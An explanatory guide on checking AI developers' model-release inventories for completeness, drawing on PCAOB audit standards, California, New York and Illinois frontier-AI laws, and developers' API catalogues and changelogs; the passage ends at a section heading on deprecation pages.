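# Checking AI developers' release lists for completeness against independent records

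## What is a release inventory, and why test its completeness?

A release inventory is an AI developer's own list of the models, including changed versions, that it made available to users during some period. An auditor asks for one to check whether the developer did something for every release, such as running its dangerous-capability tests or obtaining a safety sign-off. The auditor treats the list as the full set of releases, picks entries from it, asks for the paperwork behind each, and reports how many had it.

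Because the auditor picks releases from the developer's list, this procedure cannot reveal a release that the developer left off, however carefully the auditor checks the others. To test the inventory for completeness, the auditor looks for missing releases by comparing the list with records produced separately, such as the catalogue of models that customers' software can call, the codes on customers' bills, or the developer's public announcements.

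Until recently, a gap in such a list mattered mostly for a developer's voluntary commitments. Three US states have now passed laws that require developers to publish a report for certain releases, and one of them, Illinois, will also require an outside audit from 2028.

### One model, from training to customers

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights change throughout training, and again when the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. When the developer freezes the weights, the result is a snapshot, which usually has a date in its identifier. A snapshot of an invented model called Heron might be named heron-2026-03-10.

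The developer's policy requires a safety sign-off before anyone outside can use the snapshot. A named manager reads the test results and either approves the snapshot or holds it back. Auditors call this a control, a step that should prevent or catch a failure. A release occurs on 17 March, when the developer opens the snapshot to customers through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

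Most customers don't want to edit their code whenever a new snapshot appears, so the developer also offers an alias, heron-latest, which points to whichever snapshot the developer chooses. In June the developer offers a second snapshot under its own dated name, and two weeks later it points the alias to that snapshot. Customers who call heron-latest now get answers from different weights, though they have changed nothing in their code.

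The population is every event that the sign-off should have covered. The inventory is the developer's list of those events, and it can be wrong.

### What counts as one release

The auditor and the developer need to agree on what counts as a release before anyone can say that one is missing. Heron's first months show how much their definitions can differ.

| Date | Event | New weights on offer | New group of users | Existing users get something different |
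|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | First snapshot opens to API customers; heron-latest points to it | Yes | Yes | No |
| 14 April | Developer loosens a filter that blocks some chemistry answers | No | No | Yes |
| 2 June | Second snapshot opens to the same customers under its own name | Yes | No | No |
| 16 June | heron-latest moves to the second snapshot | No | No | Yes |
| 1 July | A new free tier opens, running the second snapshot | No | Yes | No |

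If only new weights count as releases, there are two. Counting releases to new groups of users as well makes three, and counting every change that reaches a user makes five. If the manager signed off on only the two snapshots, the developer's compliance rate is 100%, 67% or 40%, depending on the definition of a release, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

The right unit depends on what the sign-off is meant to check. If it checks what the weights are capable of, a count of two is defensible. If it checks what a user can get out of the product, it is hard to justify leaving out the loosened filter in April, which may matter more than the new snapshot in June. Whether to count the moved alias is less clear, because the second snapshot had already passed review but far more traffic reached it overnight.

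It is probably safest for the inventory to list all five events, each with a note on whether it needed a sign-off and why. An auditor can then challenge a decision that an event needed no sign-off, which wouldn't be possible if the event were left out.

### When the law has to choose

California's SB 53 makes this choice of unit a legal question. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU rules govern.

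The act's transparency report requirement is the one relevant to an auditor of releases. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an earlier one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

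The act does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough, so they set the test for when they owe the report.

If Heron is large enough to qualify, the developer owes a report by 17 March. The second snapshot in June needs one only if it differs substantially from the first. The April filter change probably needs no report, because the act defines a frontier model by its training, and the modifications it names, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both alter weights. This is an inference from the wording, and a regulator could read it differently. The moved alias and the free tier seem unlikely to need reports, because third parties already had access to the second snapshot.

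The act's definition of "deploy" further limits which releases count. It covers making a model available to a third party, which excludes use by the developer's own staff (the act has separate duties for that). It also excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving an outside laboratory access to Heron in early March to probe it for weaknesses is not a deployment. A preview for fifty customers who file bug reports while they build products on the model is harder to classify, and the developer makes the initial judgment about its primary purpose. An inventory limited to deployments as the act defines them can be complete for SB 53 and still omit releases that need a sign-off under the developer's own policy.

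OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI publishes to meet SB 53, does not use the phrase "substantially modified". For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating a model's report when it has reason to think that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident. The framework mentions the release of an updated model only as something that may prompt a lighter evaluation, which could then show that the report needs updating.

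This rule depends on changes in risk rather than changes in weights, which makes sense for safety. But it makes releases harder to count, because an outsider can see a new identifier but not the developer's internal judgement that nothing material changed. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, proposes a federal law under which developers would update their published documentation "if models are substantially modified", and its summary of the proposal does not define that phrase either. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), summarised the duty as "a transparency report for each released model", which leaves open whether Heron's second snapshot is a second model.

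The unit also affects the penalty a developer could face. California's penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, so if each missing report is a violation, the maximum penalty is larger under a rule that counts five releases than under one that counts two.

New York and Illinois use the same trigger as California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on new and substantially modified models. The act's original version did not require a transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers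 must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The act specifies only that the statement include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office may ask for more, but it doesn't have to ask for a list of models that could be used to check a release inventory.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly audit. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to carry it out, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this requirement a first for a US state AI law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the law adds independent verification, whereas earlier laws relied on developers' own disclosures. California's legislators had considered requiring audits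 from 2030 but removed the requirement from SB 53 before it passed.

The Illinois audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the release reports, so a conclusion that a developer "substantially complied" also covers reports for models the developer may never have mentioned. The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and requires the auditor to describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, but it sets out no procedure for establishing which models the developer deployed. Financial auditors have faced the same difficulty with company-made lists for decades, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors of US listed companies, has requirements for it.

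### Forty on the list, ten off it

Suppose a developer gives its auditor an inventory of 40 releases, and all 40 have a safety sign-off. In the same period, the developer made ten other releases that are not on the list and have no sign-off.

If the auditor draws ten entries from the list, all ten have sign-offs. The same is true of a sample of 20 and of all 40 entries, so the measured rate is 100% each time. The true rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, because the list omits ten releases that have no sign-off. A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from checking part of the list, and here that error was already zero.

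If the auditor could draw from all 50 releases, a random sample of 10 would miss every unsigned release only about 8% of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so about 0.3% of the time.

The size of the mistake depends on two things, and a little algebra separates them. Let the list hold N releases, of which a share p have a sign-off, and let M unlisted releases have a sign-off rate of q. The list then overstates the true rate by

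M / (N + M) × (p − q).

In the example, the overstatement is 10/50 × (1 − 0), or 20 percentage points. If half of the ten unlisted releases had gone through review, it would be 10 points. If all ten had, the compliance figure would be correct, even though the list would be just as incomplete.

Gaps in an inventory are sometimes harmless clerical slips, spread evenly over reviewed and unreviewed releases, but often a release is missing from the list for the same reason it has no sign-off. Many inventories are built from the review process. Someone opens a review ticket, the manager approves it, and the ticket becomes a line on the list. A team that ships a model without opening a ticket therefore skips both the review and the list. In that case p is close to 100%, because only approved releases are listed, and q is close to zero, which is the worst case in the formula. The auditor could then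 find full compliance however many releases had skipped review.

### Two directions of testing

An auditor can compare an inventory with another record in either direction, and the direction determines which errors can turn up.

To test the list's accuracy, the auditor takes an entry from it, say heron-2026-03-10, and looks for it in the API catalogue. If it is there with the right date, the entry is real and correctly described. This test catches invented entries, wrong dates and releases that the developer planned but never made. It cannot catch omissions, because the auditor only looks up items that are already on the list.

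To test completeness, the auditor takes an identifier from the independent catalogue and looks for it on the developer's release list. An identifier that isn't on the list may be a missing release, and the auditor can then ask whether that release had a sign-off.

Suppose the catalogue in the example contains all 40 listed releases and six of the ten unlisted ones. An auditor who looks up each listed release in the catalogue finds all 40 and learns nothing about the unlisted ones. Checking each catalogue entry against the list instead reveals six missing releases. None has a sign-off, so the measured sign-off rate falls from 100% to 40 out of 46, or about 87%. That is closer to the truth but still too high, because four releases are absent from both records. A second record with different gaps might include some of them.

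An auditor may mistake a thorough accuracy check for a completeness check. A work paper showing that the auditor traced every inventory entry to the catalogue is strong evidence of accuracy, but tracing in this easier direction can't find releases missing from the inventory.

### Three questions to ask of any record

The value of checking a record's entries against a release inventory depends on the record. If the record were copied from the inventory, the two would match even if releases were missing from both. An auditor can roughly judge a record's value by asking who writes it, what event triggers a new entry, and whether the inventory's owner can alter it.

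The safety team's log of sign-offs does badly on all three. The people who keep the inventory also write the log, add each entry when a review is completed, and can edit it afterwards. A release that skipped review will be missing from both the log and the inventory.

The transparency reports that SB 53 requires are public, and a false one carries legal risk. But the developer writes them, and has to publish one only when it concludes that a model is new or substantially modified. If a team never put its model up for review, probably no one has reached that conclusion. The Illinois act requires the risk summaries in these reports to be machine-readable, which will make them easier to match against an inventory but no more independent of it.

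The developer's billing system produces the invoice in a customer's files, so the developer did write it. But the customer's use of a model triggered it, whether or not anyone had reviewed that model, and the safety team cannot change the customer's copy. In those last two respects, the invoice is about as independent as a record can be.

The trigger probably deserves the most weight of the three. Deliberate tampering is rarer than a skipped step, and a record whose entries depend on the same step as the inventory will have the same gaps even when everyone involved is honest. Whether entries can be altered matters most when the auditor suspects concealment. For a record inside the company, the answer depends on who has permission to edit entries and whether the system keeps an edit history that those people cannot erase.

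## What do audit standards require of a list the company produced?

Financial auditors usually test lists that the company produced, such as its sales for the year or the machines it bought, by picking entries to check. The PCAOB (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies. It sets the rules for those audits and inspects a selection of them, so it has both a rule about company-made lists and evidence of how auditors break it.

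### The rule in AS 1105

Paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

An auditor can test a release inventory either by comparing it with other records or by testing the system that produces it. Suppose Heron's developer has a deployment system that blocks customer access to a snapshot until someone has created an inventory entry for it. Auditors call this an automated application control. If it worked all year, every snapshot that went through the system is on the list.

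To rely on the lock, the auditor has to show that nobody could switch it off or secretly edit its code. That depends on the developer's IT general controls, meaning its rules about who can access and change its systems. But even good IT general controls don't show that the deployment system is the only way to reach customers. If a partnerships team sends a model straight to a cloud company that resells it, the lock never operates and the model is missing from the inventory. Testing controls alone therefore seems a weak way to check that the inventory is complete, unless the auditor has a separate reason to think no other route exists.

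The requirement for enough detail is easier to meet, though a developer could still fail it. An entry such as "Heron, second quarter" might cover the June snapshot, the moved alias, or both. The auditor cannot match it to a dated identifier in another record, so each entry needs an identifier, a date and the group of users who got access.

Under paragraph .17 of AS 1105, an answer from company staff is also not sufficient evidence by itself, even if the head of safety sincerely believes that the list is complete. Checking more entries does not help, because a larger quantity of the same evidence cannot make up for its poor quality (paragraph .05). In the earlier example, even checking all 40 entries would not be a 100 percent examination as defined in paragraph .24, because that covers the entire population, which was 50.

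Under paragraph .07, the relevance of evidence also depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find understatement or overstatement. For a release inventory, understatement means missing releases, so the test has to start from the independent record.

### When a control relies on a report

Companies also use lists to check their own work. Suppose that every quarter a manager at Heron's developer receives a system-generated report of the models released and confirms that each has a sign-off. The manager can review only the models in the report, and is no more able to notice a missing one than an auditor who has only the inventory. An auditor could therefore inspect four signed reports and conclude that the review works, even if the reports left out some models.

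The PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires auditors of a company's internal control over financial reporting to test the controls that matter to their conclusion. Staff Audit Practice Alert 11, from 2013, deals with controls that use system-generated reports. According to the summary of the alert in the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), the effectiveness of such a control is limited by the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness. When a manager's review uses such a report, the auditor has to test both the review and the controls over the report.

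For example, the query behind the report might select only models whose review status is "approved" or "rejected". A model that nobody reviewed has neither status, so it would never appear in the report, and the manager would find nothing wrong in any quarter.

AS 2201 ranks the ways to test a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, observing, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Even the strongest test would fail here if the auditor repeated the manager's check on the same report. A walkthrough would do better. In a financial audit, this means following one transaction from its origin through the company's systems into its books. For a release, the auditor could follow a snapshot from the end of training to the first customer request, and ask at each step whether the snapshot could have gone ahead without a review. That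 might expose the faulty query, but it would not show how many models the query had already hidden.

### What inspectors have found

*Inspection Observations* reports that about 17% of the PCAOB's comment forms in both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described a failure to test company data or reports properly. A comment form is the inspectors' written notice to an audit firm of a deficiency they observed. The figure is a share of comment forms, not audits. It combines failures to test completeness with failures to test accuracy, and includes data from outside service providers. The PCAOB staff specifically mention auditors who selected items from lists without testing whether the lists were complete, in some cases for accounts with a significant risk of misstatement.

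The staff's example is fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. To test the year's additions, an auditor asks the company for a listing and picks items from it. The staff say the auditor needs the complete population of additions in the system of record, which here is the detailed register behind the figure in the accounts. If the auditor does not test the listing for completeness, errors or fictitious additions may go undetected, because the auditor cannot pick a made-up machine that is in the register but not on the listing.

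The same reasoning applies to releases, with the inventory in place of the listing and a model that customers could use without a sign-off in place of the made-up machine.

Releases are harder to check than fixed assets in one respect, because fixed assets have a total. If the listing adds up to $12 million and the register to $13 million, the auditor knows that $1 million is missing before selecting any machines. An inventory of 40 releases has no equivalent total to match, so the auditor can't detect a missing release this way.

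The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes similar failures. Inspectors that year visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Some audit teams had not sufficiently tested whether the population from which they picked journal entries was complete. Auditors search these entries, the individual postings in a company's books, for signs that managers have manipulated the results, so somebody may have a motive to leave one out. Other teams did not test the accuracy and completeness of the lists of goods in stock at the end of the period.

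Inspectors also found teams that had not tested controls over reports that another control relied on. One team judged a control's design without considering that the person operating it had incomplete information, which is the problem with the manager's quarterly review. Most of the update's examples also appeared in the previous year's edition, because inspectors found the same deficiencies in both years.

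### The fall in serious deficiencies

Inspection results have improved since then, at least on the PCAOB's main measure, which is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without having obtained enough evidence to support it. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a further drop to 8% in 2025. Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe a typical audit.

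George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds that chance produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. He calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't show how much of the fall came from better audits and how much from more lenient inspections.

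Kramer's evidence for gentler inspections is circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The PCAOB had also published a study of the previous year's improvement but did not publish one this time. Kramer suspects that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the staff had proposed. The process is confidential, and Kramer concedes that any answer is speculative.

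The profession reads the results differently. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) treats the decline as meaningful progress and notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. It also cautions that results may not be comparable from year to year, which equally weakens the arguments for and against progress.

The timing gives the firms some support. The PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, was already reporting fewer serious flaws and crediting the firms' efforts in September 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). Real improvement probably accounts for part of the fall, but the public record doesn't show how much.

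The rate covers serious deficiencies of every kind, so neither side's case settles whether auditors now test lists more carefully. The results for BDO and Grant Thornton, the two next-largest firms in the 2025 inspections, give a more direct clue. Their rates were 34% and 33%, and Ho and Flook report that the testing of data or reports was still among the most common serious deficiencies at both firms.

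### Outside records that pass through the company

Some records start outside a company but reach the auditor through it, such as a customer's purchase order that the company stores and later copies for the auditor. AS 1105 had no specific rule for such records until the PCAOB added paragraph .10A, which applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that the new paragraph exists because the company holds the record and could change it before the auditor receives it. The auditor now has to understand where the record came from and what the company did to it, then test either the record for changes or the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it. To test the record, the auditor can compare it with what the company originally received or with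 a copy obtained directly from the outside source. Converting European dates to the American format does no harm, but deleting an entry, even by accident, may make the record unreliable.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) provides an exception under which inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the separate test because there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the record unreliable. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) works through three cases.

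| What the company hands over | What the company did with it | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| PDF invoices from many small vendors | Stored them as received | Skips the separate test, because a change that matters is a remote possibility |
| Customer payments from a bank's automated feed | Converted the feed for its own accounting system | Compares a selection of payments with bank statements, or tests the controls over the feed |
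| A file of tax rates | Typed the rates into its tax system and exported them | Compares the file with the rates on tax authorities' websites |

An AI developer might hold a similar record. Suppose a cloud company resells Heron and sends the developer a monthly statement of the models its customers used. The developer loads the statements into a spreadsheet and gives the auditor an export. Of the three cases, this most resembles the bank feed, because the developer has processed the data. The exception for invoices doesn't apply well here because it relies on each invoice being a small fraction of the year's expenses, so that altering one changes little. A single row deleted from the spreadsheet could have been the only trace of an unreviewed model.

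An auditor who copied the bank-feed test exactly would still miss the deleted row. In the staff's example, the auditor picks payments from the company's data and looks for them on the bank statements to confirm that recorded revenue is real. To test completeness, the auditor should get the statement from the reseller and look for each model it names on the developer's list. If the reseller attaches a disclaimer, for instance that the statement leaves out customers on private contracts, a note in AS 1105 requires the auditor to consider how far the disclaimer reduces the statement's reliability.

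The developer's own API catalogue is different because the developer writes it, so the ordinary rule in paragraph .10 applies however the catalogue reaches the auditor. It still matters who retrieves it, because an employee who exports the catalogue might filter out retired models or lose a row, and the auditor would see only the result. If the auditor queries the catalogue from an account the auditor controls, no employee handles the output before the auditor sees it. Under paragraph .08, evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

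Under the same paragraph, a knowledgeable source independent of the company is preferable to purely internal ones. A direct query gives the auditor a faithful copy of the catalogue, but it doesn't provide an independent source, because the developer still decides what is in the catalogue.

### Do these rules apply to a safety audit?

PCAOB standards apply to auditors of the accounts of public companies, brokers and dealers, but not to someone who audits an AI developer's safety practices. If the developer is a public company, its financial auditor has to test the lists used to prepare the accounts, but doesn't have to test a list of model releases that wasn't used for them.

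Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to imposing such a duty. Its yearly audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the standards of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. The AICPA writes them for audits of financial statements and expects auditors to adapt them where necessary even for an audit of the controls behind those statements, so an audit of model releases would need far more adapting.

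On a strict reading of "best practices", the Illinois auditor would follow accountants' approach to evidence and need some proof that a release list is complete before drawing conclusions from it. On a looser reading, the phrase could mean whatever AI evaluators usually do, which might include nothing about lists. The strict reading seems to fit the words better, though a regulator may disagree.

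Even the strict reading doesn't settle how many missing releases an auditor should tolerate. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts, so a missing $200 invoice rarely matters. Under a note in AS 2201, a control can also be effective without working every time. But a missing release has no dollar value to judge it by, and it could be the developer's most capable model. With only 50 releases in a year, it is probably reasonable to expect an explanation for every omission.

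Testing a list for completeness is more familiar work for auditors than judging catastrophic risk, which the Illinois audit also requires. IT auditors already have to check whether lists of who can access a system are complete, and ISACA's *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-Generated Reports* warns them against taking a "leap of faith" because a report looks neat. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist, which may be right about the audit as a whole.

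A safety audit could use another standard, such as ISAE 3000. This is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, so it suits a safety audit better than rules for auditing accounts do. The Illinois wording doesn't name it, and the developer and auditor would have to agree to use it.

A developer's own audit staff, who are guided by internal audit standards, could not carry out the Illinois audit, but they could test the inventory before the outside auditor arrives. BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* offers steps for both internal and external auditors, starting with the system and query that produced the list and the systems that feed it. For Heron's developer, that first step might be enough to find the query that hides unreviewed models.

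Because the Illinois wording leaves so much open, the developer and auditor could sensibly settle the matter in their contract. A safety auditor is free to adopt paragraph .10 voluntarily. The contract could also name the outside records the auditor will use and require the auditor to obtain them directly. The auditor's right of access under SB 315 helps with records the developer holds, including, as Wilson Sonsini notes, unredacted versions of what it publishes. A reseller doesn't owe the auditor such access, so the developer may need to ask the reseller to cooperate.

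The contract should also cover reporting. The law requires the developer to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving the report. The state agency and the attorney general can request the full text. A member of the public could read in the summary that every release the auditor tested had a sign-off, without being able to tell whether anyone had tested the list for completeness.

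## What do API catalogues, changelogs and announcements record?

An auditor can start looking for missing releases in an AI developer's API catalogues, changelogs and announcements, most of which can be read without asking the developer for anything. Most of the gaps in these records exist because developers write them to tell customers which models work now and which will soon stop working, while an auditor needs a list of every model that anyone could use at any point in the period.

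### Anthropic's API catalogue, field by field

Developers add models to an API catalogue, a list that customers' software can retrieve. To retrieve Anthropic's catalogue, the software sends a request with an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's account. Anthropic's *List Models* describes what each entry contains.

| Field | Contents | What an auditor should watch for |
|---|---|---|
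| id | The model's identifier | Best field for matching, but recent ones, such as claude-opus-5-5, contain no date |
| display_name | A readable name | Useful for matching announcements, which may give only this name and no identifier |
| created_at | The release date | May be a placeholder if the date is unknown |
| lifecycle | Active, deprecated or retired | Deprecated models still work, but only for customers who already had access |
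| deprecated_at | Date of the latest deprecation | An earlier deprecation leaves no trace |
| retires_at | Scheduled retirement date | Anthropic can revise it, and a past date doesn't prove that the model is gone |
| line | The model's family, such as opus | Blank for a model outside any family |
| capabilities, max_input_tokens, max_tokens | The features a model supports and how much text it can handle | A difference between two saved copies may point to an unannounced change |

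The remaining field, type, is always "model". No field records who can call a model, the filters around it or the aliases that point to it. Of the five events in Heron's first months, this kind of catalogue would show only the two new snapshots.

The API response published in hikari-dev's *Obtaining a List of Claude Models Using the Anthropic API* (2026) omits aliases. It includes claude-opus-4-5-20251101 but not claude-opus-4-5, the undated name for the same model. Some aliases also move to new snapshots. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview*. The catalogue doesn't record the dates of those moves.

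The beta version of the model-listing endpoint, documented in German in Anthropic's *Modelle auflisten*, adds a field to each model's entry listing the models a customer can choose as fallbacks. An identifier that appears in that field but has no entry of its own is worth asking the developer about.

### How a careless query loses releases

Anthropic's endpoint leaves out retired models by default. It also returns only 20 entries at a time, newest first, with a has_more field that shows whether there are more. Neither default produces an error, so an auditor could easily save an incomplete list and treat it as the independent record.

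Suppose an auditor checks Anthropic's inventory for 2025 in early December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven models with 2025 dates in their identifiers, but Anthropic has since retired five of them, so the auditor's result depends on the query.

| Query | 2025 models returned |
|---|---|
| Default settings, May 2026 | 6 of 7 |
| Default settings, December 2026 | 2 of 7 |
| Retired models included, first page only, December 2026 | 4 of 7 |
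| Retired models included, all pages, December 2026 | 7 of 7 |

The May figure comes from hikari-dev's saved response. The December figures are calculated, assuming that the catalogue holds the same models as the deprecations page and that all of them are visible to the auditor's account. The first page includes only four because 16 models from 2026 come before them.

An auditor can avoid these errors by requesting all three lifecycle stages, raising the limit to its maximum of 1,000 and confirming that has_more is false. Anthropic's software libraries can fetch later pages automatically, but *Claude Model Catalog*, a reference for programmers, warns against reading the data field directly because that bypasses the automatic paging. hikari-dev's script read only that field, which did no harm because nine models fit on one page.

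Filtering by date can also omit releases. When Anthropic doesn't know a model's release date, the created_at field may hold an "epoch value", which in most software means 1 January 1970. An auditor who keeps only entries dated 2025 would drop such a model without noticing.

Even the genuine dates can be a day or two early. In hikari-dev's response, Claude Opus 4.7 is dated 14 April 2026, but Anthropic's *Release notes* for its consumer apps put the launch on 16 April. The response also dates Opus 4.6 a day earlier than the release notes do. Dates inside identifiers can be much further off. For example, claude-opus-4-5-20251101 was released on 24 November 2025. These differences matter only for a release near the start or end of the period, but an auditor should record which date came from which source.

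Sample responses in API documentation are not evidence of release dates. One in a 2025 version of Anthropic's API reference gave Claude Sonnet 4 a release date of 19 February 2025, almost three months before the date in the model's identifier.

The auditor should save each raw response with the time, the exact request and the account that sent it. Repeating the query throughout the period, perhaps weekly, also helps because a response shows the catalogue only as it was when the query was made.

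### OpenAI's shorter entries

OpenAI's *List models* describes a simpler catalogue. Each entry has the model's identifier, its creation time, the organisation that owns it and, optionally, a shutdown date. The creation time may not be when customers got access to the model.

OpenAI's endpoint returns "currently available models" and has no option to request retired ones, so saving its output repeatedly matters more than it does for Anthropic's. For example, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, o3 and four related models on 11 December 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, an auditor who first queries the endpoint on 12 December will find none of the six, though customers used them for most of the year.

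The shutdown date is also a recent addition, missing from an earlier version of OpenAI's *List models*. It shows in advance that an entry will disappear. An empty field means only that OpenAI has not announced a date.

### Do restricted models appear to every account?

API catalogues don't list every model to every account, and at OpenAI some models don't appear even to accounts that can use them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders of computer systems access to models that refuse fewer hacking-related requests, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to the programme's troubleshooting guide, some Daybreak models "may not appear in /models endpoint", which is the API catalogue, and customers should test their access by sending the model a request. In an August 2026 version of the guide, OpenAI explained that customers may be able to use some models before they appear in model lists.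 This suggests that the models are added later, but neither version gives a deadline for adding them.

The Daybreak models show that listing a model in the catalogue and serving it through the API are separate steps, so a developer can serve a model without listing it.

Whether Anthropic's API lists a restricted model also seems to depend on the account. hikari-dev's response has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which was open only to selected organisations. Most likely the account had no access to the model, although the published table could also have left it out.

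An auditor should query the catalogue from both an ordinary account and one approved for restricted models, and compare the results. OpenAI grants this approval to a particular project within an organisation, so two keys from the same customer can give different access. A developer that sets up the approved account for the auditor also decides what that account can access, so a customer who already has approval would be a more independent source.

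An auditor can check for a model missing from the catalogue by sending it a request directly, but only if they already know its identifier from another source. Even then, a failed request to a model such as gpt-6-cyber could mean either that the account lacks access or that the model doesn't exist.

The catalogue also doesn't show differences in how one model behaves for different users. Approved customers can send requests to gpt-6-sol with a Daybreak setting that reduces refusals, while everyone else gets the standard safeguards under the same identifier. Opening that setting to a new group is more like the April change to Heron's chemistry filter than a new snapshot, and it adds nothing to the list.

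### Changelogs

A changelog is a dated list of changes that someone at the developer decided customers should know about and wrote up. An entry does not depend on a safety sign-off, so a changelog is more useful than the sign-off log for finding skipped reviews. However, the developer can edit the changelog at any time.

Changelogs can reveal restricted models that the catalogue omits. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model for approved organisations, on 30 October 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. An auditor should read these entries closely, because the changelog describes an earlier Rosalind model as "generally available" in the same sentence that limits it to approved research.

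Changelogs also record some changes that produce no new model identifier. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Anthropic began watermarking the text of three existing models on 3 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. An auditor who relied on the catalogue would not know to check whether the developer's policy required a safety sign-off for either change.

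Moved aliases provide weaker evidence. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest in May 2026 and updated it in June, August and October. The entries do not identify the snapshot behind the alias, so an auditor can tell that customers got a different model but not which weights they got. The alias follows the model that ChatGPT uses, so each update also suggests that ChatGPT had changed.

A changelog entry can cover several releases. OpenAI's entry for 9 July covers three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and an alias that sends requests for gpt-5.6 to Sol. Counting the entry as one release would miss two models. Auditors should list every identifier in an entry, including those in the body text, before comparing the list with the inventory.

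A developer may also keep several changelogs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* direct readers to separate logs for its consumer apps and for Claude Code, its programming tool. These logs can differ because the products change at different times. Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from its apps and Claude Code on 16 January 2026, but API customers could use Opus 4 until June and Opus 4.1 until August.

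The logs also differ in which models they list. The apps log for 9 June 2026 has the heading "Claude Fable 5 launch", and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model released the same day, appears only in the title of the linked blog post. An auditor who collected only the launch headings would miss Mythos 5. Later headings name both models, because Anthropic suspended access to them on 12 June and announced the return of access on 1 July. The auditor and developer need to agree whether restoring a model counts as a release, particularly if its safeguards changed in between.

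Since developers can revise their logs, the auditor should save dated copies. In its entry for 15 July 2026, Anthropic says it is correcting earlier notes about where a feature was available. Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*, an outside tracker, records both the date on an entry and the date when its software first detected it, which were 9 and 10 November for Claude Fable 5.2. A long gap between the two dates could mean that the developer added the entry late.

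### Deprecation pages

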